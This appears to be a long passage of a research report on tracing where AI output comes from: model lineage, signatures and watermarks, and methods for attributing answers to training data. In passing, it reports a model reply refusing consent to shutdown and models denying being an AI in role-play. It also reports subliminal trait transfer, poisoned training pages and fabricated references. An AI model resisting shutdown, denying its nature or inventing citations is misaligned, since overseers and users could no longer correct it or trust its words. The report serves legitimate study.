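When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can look in them for signs of which earlier models it was built from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and describes the record of which model was fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". In September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but users compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

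Training gives networks of the same design a common structure, so even unrelated models can have similar weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove this common structure and score the similarity of what is left. In tests on small networks and GPT-2, the score perfectly separated descendants from independent models. It recognised descendants even after developers had fine-tuned them, merged them, deleted some of their weights or stored the weights less precisely. It also correctly identified three of ten public LLaMA-2 models as related and the other seven as unrelated.

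The score treats distilled models as unrelated, because distillation transfers behaviour without copying any weights. It is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem, to tackle once the models are known to belong to one family.

*modelDNA* lists at least ten papers describing lineage signals that survive further training and merging, and in some cases deliberate rearrangement of the weights. Its designers worry less about disguise than about false accusations, which they consider the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. But these tests do not work when a company keeps its weights private. If that company has distilled a rival's model, outsiders can rely only on the resulting model's behaviour and any account records the rival releases.

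### Signed statements and proofs

A provider could sign its answers cryptographically. *AEX* (2026) proposes a way for an API to attach a signed statement linking a response to its request. A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key vouched for the pair, and checking it can reveal unauthorised changes by a reseller in between. It does not show which model wrote the response. As *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, the signer is the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

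Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, can certify what code it is running, so an outside checker could confirm that a specific model produced a specific output. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the technology is well established but none of the four major providers it examined (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) offers it through its model API.

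A zero-knowledge proof would also let a provider prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. That system also proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Production systems round their numbers differently, so an honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a valid proof.

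Even a flawless proof that required little computation would only link a reply to a particular set of weights. The user would still have to rely on the company to name those weights and explain how it made them.

### Marks in the output

A watermark can help identify the source of text that has been copied out of a chat. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks among them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude chose the words.

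A watermark match shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Text without a match could still be AI-written, since another company's AI would use a different key or no watermark. In August 2026 OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

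Completely rewriting a text removes its watermark. Short or factual passages, such as a one-line answer that peace lilies are poisonous to cats, hardly carry one because they leave the model few choices of wording. Search Engine Journal reports that the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content does not require watermarks in free-form text of under 200 tokens. A cat owner couldn't check the answer for a watermark anyway, because the detector is for now available only to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

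Files can carry a signed note in their metadata, in a standard format called C2PA. OpenAI began adding these notes to images from DALL-E 3 in 2024, and Claude now adds them to common image formats. Anyone can read them, for example with the tool on Anthropic's page *Check if a file was made with Claude*. A valid note is better evidence than a watermark because it does not depend on statistics, but a screenshot of the image won't include it.

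### Whether one is talking to an AI at all

Whether a model is an AI is the easiest origin question to get answered truthfully, because the correct answer is the same for every model, maker and version. The answer never goes out of date, and a model can learn it even from a rival model's text. When Claude-Sonnet-5 answers that it is GPT-5, it names the wrong maker but still correctly implies that it is an AI. Post-training also repeats this answer often, as Šekrst's phrase counts showed.

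The service can also display the answer in an on-screen label, without involving the model. Since August 2026, EU law has required that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

Role-play is the main risk, as Šekrst's diary prompt showed. An operator can write a human name and life story into the system prompt, and a model that stays in character may deny being an AI. An on-screen label doesn't depend on the model's character.

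### What the name depends on

Lehr and colleagues also tested whether changing the name given to a model changes which name it associates with itself. They gave models a list of words, some like "me" and "mine" and others like "they" and "theirs", and had them write one of two model names beside each. When a line in the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 98% of its pairings linked GPT with "me". When the line identified it as Gemini, 94% linked Gemini with "me" instead. That was a stronger association than Gemini 2.0 Flash showed when correctly identified as Gemini, since it made the same link in 81% of its pairings against GPT.

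The name usually stayed the same when only the weights changed, but it changed when only the line did. A correct name is therefore installed knowledge, and by the causation condition it is weak evidence about which weights are running. Models can usually name their maker, because developers train them to and the maker rarely changes. They can give their version if the operator has written it into the system prompt and kept it current.

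The provider has to answer the remaining questions about origin, because it has the records of which model handled a request and whether the company trained that model on a rival's outputs. Outsiders can check some of this with behavioural tests, or by examining the weights if the company has published them. A user who suspects that a service has switched models will learn little by asking the model, because the old and new models may have the same system prompt.

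## Training influence: what it means for data to have shaped an answer

A provider's records can show which model answered the cat owner's question, but no record shows whose writing led the model to say "poisonous". Even someone with all the training data and unlimited computing power would first have to decide what "led" means, because a document can be related to an answer in several ways.

### Four relations between a document and an answer

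A document influenced an answer if the answer would have been different, or less probable, without that document in the training data. The document supports the answer if it states the same facts, and resembles the answer if the two share much of their wording. The model reproduced the document if the answer contains a passage the model memorised from it.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose the assistant replies: "Peace lilies are poisonous to cats. This information is for general guidance only and does not replace professional advice." The table shows how four imaginary documents relate to that reply.

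| Document | Influenced | Supports | Resembles | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An example dialogue about ladders, without which the model would have refused to answer safety questions | Yes | No | No | No |
| A Finnish veterinary leaflet published after training ended | No | Yes | No | No |
| A page that the developer left out of the training data, reading "Tiger lilies are poisonous to cats" | No | No | Yes | No |
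| A long page of insurance terms ending in the same disclaimer as thousands of other training pages | No | No | No | Yes |

The insurance page shares one sentence with the reply, the disclaimer, but the rest of it is about something else. The page had no influence on the reply because the model would have learned the disclaimer from the other pages without it.

The owner can read the document to check whether it supports the answer, and the developer can search the training data for the passage to check whether the model reproduced it. Checking whether the data influenced the answer requires finding out what the model would have said if it had been trained differently.

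### Influence as removal

To run a counterfactual test on a training document, a developer would delete it from the training data, train the model again and compare the two models:

influence of z on f = f(model trained with z) − f(model trained without z)

Here z is the document and f is any quantity measurable on a model, such as the log-probability of the word "poisonous" after the owner's question. A positive result means the document made the word more likely. The choice of f matters because different parts of a reply can have different sources. For example, veterinary pages might account for "poisonous", while the polite tone might come from post-training dialogues.

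Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, describe removing data and retraining the model as the gold standard for measuring influence, but infeasible. Retraining the largest Olmo 3 model once for each of a thousand candidate pages, at $2.75 million a run, would cost $2.75 billion and take the training cluster about 153 years. The pretraining data contains nearly six billion pages, at a thousand tokens a page.

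Training also involves chance, which more money would not remove. The starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that earlier methods could therefore predict only how newly trained models would behave on average without a document. The cat owner is asking about one particular model, so the comparison run has to repeat every random choice of the original run, leaving the missing document as the only difference.

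### The influence function

Statisticians have long had a way to estimate the effect of removing one observation without redoing the whole analysis. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. If there are N training documents, each normally counts for 1/N of the total, and removing a document reduces its share to zero. The influence function gives the rate at which f changes when a document's share increases by a tiny amount:

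I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of all the model's weights after training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which is higher when the model predicts the document's text badly. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would make the model much worse at predicting the other documents, and enlarges movements that would hardly affect them.
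- ∇f(θ) lists how much the measured quantity changes with each weight. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

Dividing I(z) by N gives an estimate of the document's influence as defined by removal.

Suppose four vets rate a plant's toxicity as 1, 3, 4 and 8, and a model with a single weight, θ, learns one number to predict all four ratings. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets θ to the average, 4. For the rating of 8, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 8 = −4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the model's prediction, f, is also 1. The formula gives −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, and dividing by the four ratings gives an estimated influence of 1.

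The average without the 8 is 2.67, so the true influence is 1.33. The estimate is a quarter too low because it assumes f changes in a straight line, and removing one rating out of four is a big change. With a million ratings, the error would be about one part in a million.

For a real model, a developer can multiply ∇f by H⁻¹ once for each question and then combine the result with the gradient of every document. This takes far less computation than retraining. But a model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, which is too large to store, so the developer has to use an approximation.

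### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, that training has reached that point, and that removing a document moves the point only slightly. Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a simple handwritten-digit classifier that meets these conditions. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the formula's predictions closely matched the results of retraining.

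They also found that a training example's influence on an answer differs from its resemblance to the input. In a classifier that told 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7. Comparing the images' pixels did not identify these harmful examples.

Large neural networks violate the assumptions. They have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between the formula and true retraining into five parts and found that three account for most of it:

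- Retraining starts from fresh random weights, while the formula starts from the finished model. With many good solutions available, the two can end up in different places.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a term to it, and this term also holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- Because training stopped early, retraining can also change the weights in ways that have nothing to do with the missing document.

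The errors from the straight-line assumption and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, what happens if someone adjusts the finished model to fit one document less well while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. These estimates are useful for finding mislabelled training examples. But the cat owner wants to know what the model would have said if it had never seen the document, and making a trained model partly forget the document may give a different result.

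### From 52 billion weights to nearly exact answers

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models it had been used on before were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues treated each layer of the network separately and replaced its part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller tables that a computer can invert.

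Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they covered only pretraining, only some of the weights in each layer, and only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages. They also checked their estimates against the adjusted-model question that Bae and colleagues had identified, not against retraining from scratch.

In later tests, described in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. They blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the method's definition of influence, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of changing the training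 data.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, estimates influence without the Hessian. It works backwards through the recorded training run, one step at a time, to calculate how a slight change in each document's share would have affected every later step and the final answer. They tested it by removing random portions of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. With 1% of the examples removed, the rank correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as they removed more, because the method still assumes that effects are proportional to the change in the data.

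Researchers can calculate the influence of training data almost exactly for at least some models, but answering each question costs three to five times as much as training the model. If that ratio held for the largest Olmo 3 model, finding out what influenced the answer about peace lilies would cost between $8 million and $14 million. Ilyas and Engstrom tested language models only on fine-tuning, which is much smaller than pretraining. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet that requirement.

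*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed by combining several predictions in each backward pass. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 chunks of children's stories and tested which chunks had influenced each of 500 predictions. A separate pass for every prediction, as in MAGIC, gave a correlation of 0.995, compared with 0.55 for 100 combined passes and 0.39 for 50.

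### When either of two pages is enough

Even a perfect calculation of removal effects can give a misleading answer. Suppose two pages in the training data include the fact that peace lilies are poisonous to cats, and the model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing either page alone changes nothing, because the model can still learn the fact from the other. Each page therefore has an influence of zero, although the model would not learn the fact if both were removed.

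*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small dataset in which three points had nonzero removal effects. Adding a copy of every point brought all the removal effects to zero.

MAGIC has the same weakness, because it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. Since removing A or B alone has no effect, it predicts that removing both will have none either. Its test scores hardly reflect this, because removing a random 1% of the data has only about a one in 10,000 chance of removing both.

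A related problem affects the gradients in the influence function. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the usual loss multiplies the gradient for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, and the document that taught the fact can appear to have very little influence.

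One solution comes from game theory. The Shapley value, originally a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, credits each document with its average contribution over every possible order of adding the documents:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of documents, n! is the number of possible orders, P is the set of documents that come before document i in a given order, and v is how well a model trained on a set performs. In this example, v is 1 if the model correctly answers whether peace lilies are poisonous to cats and 0 if it doesn't. In the order A, B, page A raises v from 0 to 1 and page B adds nothing. In the order B, A, page B raises v from 0 to 1 and page A adds nothing. Each page's average contribution is therefore one half, and the two contributions add up to the total effect of 1.

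Now suppose the owner asks about a "Spathiphyllum", and the model can answer only if it has learned from a third page, C, that this is another name for the peace lily. The model needs C and either A or B to answer. In each order, credit goes to the page that completes this requirement.

| Order | Page that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
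| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets two-thirds of the credit, while A and B get one-sixth each. If influence were measured by removal, C would have an influence of 1, and A and B would each have zero.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this idea to training data. They argued that a fair measure should give no value to a document that never makes a difference and equal value to documents that always contribute equally. A document's value over a set of test questions should also be the sum of its values for each question. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, apart from a choice of scale. They stressed that a document's value depends on the training method, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

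The calculation costs even more than removal. With n documents there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and computing v for each one requires training a model on it. For 20 pages, that is 1,048,576 models, or about $2.9 trillion at the price of the largest Olmo 3 model. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by sampling random orders and stopping when adding documents hardly changes v, but this still requires training many models.

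*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by dividing the credit for each small update to the weights among the training examples, then adding up each example's shares. This measures contributions to one particular run, which suits the cat owner's question. But *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs its test data before training begins, so the developer would have to know the owner's question in advance.

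The Shapley value is also only one reasonable way to share credit. The Banzhaf value, also used to measure voting power, gives equal weight to every possible set of other documents. For the Spathiphyllum question, it gives C 3/4 and the other pages 1/4 each, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one. Zhang and colleagues found that adding randomly labelled points to their dataset reduced the total Shapley value of the original points by more than a quarter but left their Banzhaf values unchanged. Shapley shares can also reward copying, which matters to anyone using them to set payments. If the publisher of B posted eight more copies and the model trained on them all, the publisher's share of the original peace-lily fact would rise from 1/2 to 9/10.

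### Facts, styles, skills and number lists

The answer about peace lilies probably depends on more than two pages. If ten thousand pages state the fact and any one would be enough, each has a removal effect of zero and a Shapley value of 1/10,000, but removing all ten thousand would change the answer. It would be accurate to tell the owner that no page mattered, that every page mattered slightly, or that the pages mattered as a group. Repetition also makes influence harder to estimate. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a leading method found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50.

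Suppose also that nearly all those pages copied a single toxicologist's report. Removing the report from the training data would not change the answer, because the copies would still be there. But if the toxicologist had never written it, most of the pages would not exist. The removal test misses this dependence because it only changes the dataset. An owner who asks whose expertise the answer rests on may be looking for the toxicologist, and calculations on the training data alone can't trace that person's contribution through the copies.

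A style isn't a claim, so no document can support it. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on literary texts from Project Gutenberg and ranked the passages by their estimated influence on sentences it generated. Removing the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retraining the model made those sentences less probable than removing passages chosen by competing methods did, though they tested only four sentences. In a related test, their method's advantage grew as they considered more passages, which they attribute to many passages usually contributing to a style. Any list of the writers who shaped a style would therefore need an arbitrary cut-off.

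Skills and general behaviour can have even more surprising sources. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining text that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the passages ranked most influential only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a scene from a novel about the computer Hal and a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert who meets a snake. The snake story contains nothing that would support the reply, and its writer was not trying to teach a machine to resist being switched off. These rankings were estimates. Across the replies studied, influence was spread over many passages, which the researchers took as a sign that models do not usually produce their answers by memorising a handful of texts.

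Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the most extreme case of training data shaping an answer without mentioning its subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction about the animal. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

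In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of replies containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training on the number lists to 50.4% afterwards. The lists clearly influenced those replies, but they neither support nor resemble them, and the model didn't reproduce the lists. Someone who searched the training data for wolves would find nothing, because the preference came from a line in the teacher's instructions that was not in the student's training data.

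The effect is fragile, however. It appeared when Nief and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% fell to 19.9% when the prompt told the student that it was ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the name used in training. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish its method, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. Subliminal learning shows that data with no visible connection to an answer can influence it, but gives little reason to think that this explains many everyday answers.

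### What a duty to answer would have to specify

The question "Whose data shaped this answer?" therefore has several correct answers, and the available tools do not all give the same one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others compared the wording or meaning of texts. Different types of method ranked the training documents quite differently, and Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods capture notions of influence that only partly overlap.

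The relation that matters depends on why someone is asking. A cat owner who wants to check the answer needs a document that supports it, whether or not the model trained on that document. A publisher who suspects copying needs to know what the model reproduced. An investigator who thinks someone planted false pages in the training data needs to measure the combined influence of those pages, since each alone might have none. A vet who wants credit needs a measure of influence and a rule for dividing the credit among people who wrote the same thing.

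A legal duty would have to specify which relation between training data and an answer it covers, such as resemblance or influence. For influence, it would also have to specify whether to count pages, authors or whole websites. If it required only "the sources that shaped the answer", a provider could run a word search and list pages that resemble the answer, including pages that had no effect on it.

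## Tracing an answer back to training documents

OLMoTrace, the best-known public tracing tool, searches the training data for the words of a model's reply. The Allen Institute for AI added it to its public chat site in 2025 for people using its OLMo models. Other tools compare meanings instead of words, or use the model's weights and activations. They need different kinds of access, and they measure different relations between a document and an answer.

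### Matching words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search of everything the model trained on, from pretraining to the final example dialogues. For OLMo 2's largest version, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data, extending each as far as the match continues within a sentence.
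2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and reply as a whole.

The software finds the most distinctive stretches by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. Three common words that each make up 1% of all text score 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If "calcium" and "oxalate" (the irritant in peace lilies) were single tokens that each made up a millionth of all text, the pair would score one in a trillion. The software would therefore rank the shorter phrase as more distinctive.

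Reading trillions of tokens for every reply would take too long, so the institute sorts the text in advance. It lists every position in the training data, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there. Software can then look up "poisonous to cats" much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, and the entries on either side show how much of the phrase appears in the data. Tracing an average reply takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors.

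This method needs the training data but not the weights. It measures the resemblance between the reply and training documents, and sometimes finds text that the model reproduced from memory. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. For example, a page containing "poisonous to cats" might be about tulips when the reply is about another plant. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

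Exact matching also misses text the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top of its results, because each changed name broke the match.

### Matching meanings

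Similarity retrieval can find reworded text. An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer converts every training document once, then converts each answer and looks for the documents with the most similar lists. A page that describes *Spathiphyllum* as toxic to felines could match the answer given to the cat owner without sharing its main words.

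This search requires only the text of the candidate documents, so anyone who has them can run it, even on an answer from a closed model. But it would return the same pages if a person had typed the same sentence about peace lilies, because the results depend on what the answer says, not on how the model produced it. The same is true of OLMoTrace's results.

### Using gradients and activations

Gradient methods try to estimate influence, the difference a document made to the model. Berdoz and colleagues work backwards from the answer. They assume that if training on the answer would change how well the model predicts a document, then training on the document changed how well the model predicts the answer. They make two copies of the model, then train one for ten small steps towards the answer and the other ten steps away from it. They measure how well each copy predicts every passage in the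 training data, and rank the passages by the difference between the two copies.

To compare methods, the researchers trained the original model for one more step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. For factual sentences based on Wikipedia, the top passage from an ordinary word search changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the gradient method's. The gradient method did better with three or more passages. For literary style, the gradient method's top 20 passages changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for the word search's. Word search may therefore be a reasonable way to trace facts, but it is poor for tracing style.

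The method needs the model's weights, all the training data and two passes through that data for every answer. Berdoz and colleagues call this impractical for industrial models, and their larger test corpus had only 230 million tokens. Predicting text takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so two passes for the largest Olmo 3 model would cost nearly $2 million per answer.

Activation methods compare documents and answers using the model's internal activations. *DataDignity* introduces one called SteerFuse, which runs each candidate document through the model and averages the resulting activations into a single direction. It then compares this direction with one calculated from the words of the answer. A close match suggests that pushing the model's activations towards the document would make the answer more likely. SteerFuse combines this match score with ordinary similarity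 retrieval.

This method requires the weights and the candidate documents, but the developer can store the directions and reuse them for every answer. The method comes closest to measuring support. A document can score highly because reading it now would push the model towards the answer, even if the model never trained on it.

### A test with invented articles

To test a tracing tool, researchers need answers whose sources they already know. For *DataDignity*, Xiaomin Li, Andrzej Banburski-Fahey and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft had three language models write encyclopedia articles about invented people, places, events and concepts. They removed near-duplicates and any article whose title seemed to match something real, which left 3,537 articles. They then continued the pretraining of nine open models, with about one to eight billion weights each, on these articles and on rewritten versions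 of them.

The researchers then asked the models five short questions about each article. Each tracing tool ranked the articles by how likely they were to be the source of a model's answer. The tool succeeded if its top ten included the right article or a rewritten version that kept the relevant facts.

Two features made the test harder than an ordinary search. First, the candidates included decoys, which had the same subject, style and much of the same wording as an article, but with the facts needed to answer the questions removed or changed. A tool that detects only resemblance would rank a decoy about as highly as the real source. Second, the researchers asked each question in five ways, because a tool can do well on plain questions by matching their words. The table shows how often the right source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

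| Wording of the question | Best retrieval baseline | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones, with a key | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

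The baseline figures are generous because they use the best of eleven retrieval methods for each combination of model and wording, so no single method averaged 37.3%. The trained ranker still beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations. Combining SteerFuse's activations with text retrieval gained only two percentage points, on average, over using the better of the two alone.

The trained ranker did best because it had learned from examples of answers paired with their true sources, along with decoys. The researchers used 80% of the articles for these examples and tested the ranker on the other 20%. Nobody has comparable examples for a real pretraining corpus, because nobody knows the true sources.

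A real corpus is also far larger. OLMo 2's training data contains about 3.2 billion documents, about 900,000 times the number of invented articles (3,537). If a tool scored only one in a thousand wrong documents above the right one, three or four of the invented articles would outrank the right one, which would still make the top ten. In OLMo 2's training data, about 3.2 million documents would outrank it.

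Pages that support an answer are easier to find in a real corpus. Thousands of pages may state that peace lilies are poisonous to cats, so a tool has a good chance of finding one. Finding the pages the model learned the fact from is much harder, and even the Microsoft test did not measure whether a tool could do this. A tool got full credit for finding any rewritten version that contained the fact, even if another version had influenced the model more.

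### When methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth measured how much the choice of tracing method matters. For pairs of training documents, they checked whether one method's scores predicted which document another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method matched words and the other used embeddings.

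The methods also differed in which documents they grouped together. Word matching often picked up standard phrases that recurred in the instructions. Gradient, activation and embedding methods were more likely to group documents that called for similar behaviour, and they sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests beside questions about a model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated.

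Liu and colleagues searched for matching words partly because they expected documents that share an answer's wording to have influenced it. The weak agreement between word matching and gradient methods casts doubt on this, at least for fine-tuning data, the only kind Schoenegger and Roth tested. A developer could reduce computing costs by using a word search to pick a thousand documents and running a gradient method on those alone, but the weak agreement suggests that the word search might discard the documents the gradient method would have ranked first.

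Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about influence, even after other methods gave negative results. For example, a publisher seeking payment could present a list of matching phrases, and the developer could reply with a gradient-based ranking that puts the publisher's pages near the bottom. Both could be genuine results from published tools. The study cannot settle such a dispute because it compared the methods only with one another, not with the results of retraining.

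### Training a model to name its sources

A developer could instead use source-aware training, which teaches the model to cite its training documents by their identifiers. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 but tested it only on artificial biographies, with each citation covering a single fact.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents. They used document titles as identifiers. Simply adding the title to the end of each passage hardly worked. On questions about the scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a model with seven billion weights were correct.

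In a test using only the invented documents, more repetition let the model name 74.6% of documents after seeing their full text, up from 27.0%. But when given a question and its own answer, it could name only 6.0%, down from 7.8%. The model had learned which title follows which text but had not learned to use that knowledge when answering.

Training the model on exercises worked better. Huang and colleagues generated some questions that named a document and asked about its contents, and others that required an answer that cited several documents. After this training, 32.6% of the model's citations were correct for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the invented documents. The software let the model cite only titles in the collection, so it could choose the wrong document but could not make one up.

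A model could also get some citations right by guessing a title that fits the topic. To check this, Huang and colleagues looked at invented documents whose titles were a poor match for the question and answer. The model still cited the right document about 40% of the time, so it had learned real links between facts and documents. Because the documents were invented, the model could hardly have learned the facts anywhere else, and a correct citation probably named the document it learned the fact from. A citation would be weaker evidence of where a model learned a fact that appears on thousands of pages.

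The training also adds 2.75 billion tokens of exercises for a collection of 390 million tokens. At the same ratio, exercises covering all of Olmo 3's pretraining text would come to more than 40 trillion tokens.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs designed to be easier to explain than ordinary models. Its score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from a large set of concepts, plus a remainder, so a user can see how much a concept added to the score.

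Its links to training data come from a similarity search rather than from that sum. Software takes the model's internal representation of a piece of its output, translates it into the format of a separate embedding model, and finds the most similar passages among about 11 billion. Madsen and colleagues write that data attribution "does not derive its scores from the model's own computation". They describe it as a scalable substitute for measuring influence, not as a causal account. The search starts from the model's internal state, so it uses more information than the words of the answer, but it still measures similarity.

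They compressed the index to speed up the search. To check whether the compression had damaged it, they searched for 1,000 passages taken from the index, and 96.8% of them appeared among the top ten results. This is evidence that the search works, but not that the passages it finds influenced the model's output.

### Asking the model directly

No language model has been shown to list its training sources reliably when a user simply asks. Models often produce what looks like a list of sources, and a growing share of the references are real.

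Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 replies they classified, 55.4% gave a paper that did not appear in any of four large indexes, and 14.9% were correct in every detail the researchers checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of replies giving a paper absent from the indexes and 31.8% fully correct.

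The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was fully correct in 54.6% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, explaining that it could not give reliable bibliographic information. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references.

Even references to real papers were often wrong in ways a reader might miss. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list only 51.7% of the time. Models typically gave the right first author and made up the others.

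How often models invent references depends on the task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 invented 18% of its references when writing short literature reviews. A model writing a review can use papers it can recall well, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular gap.

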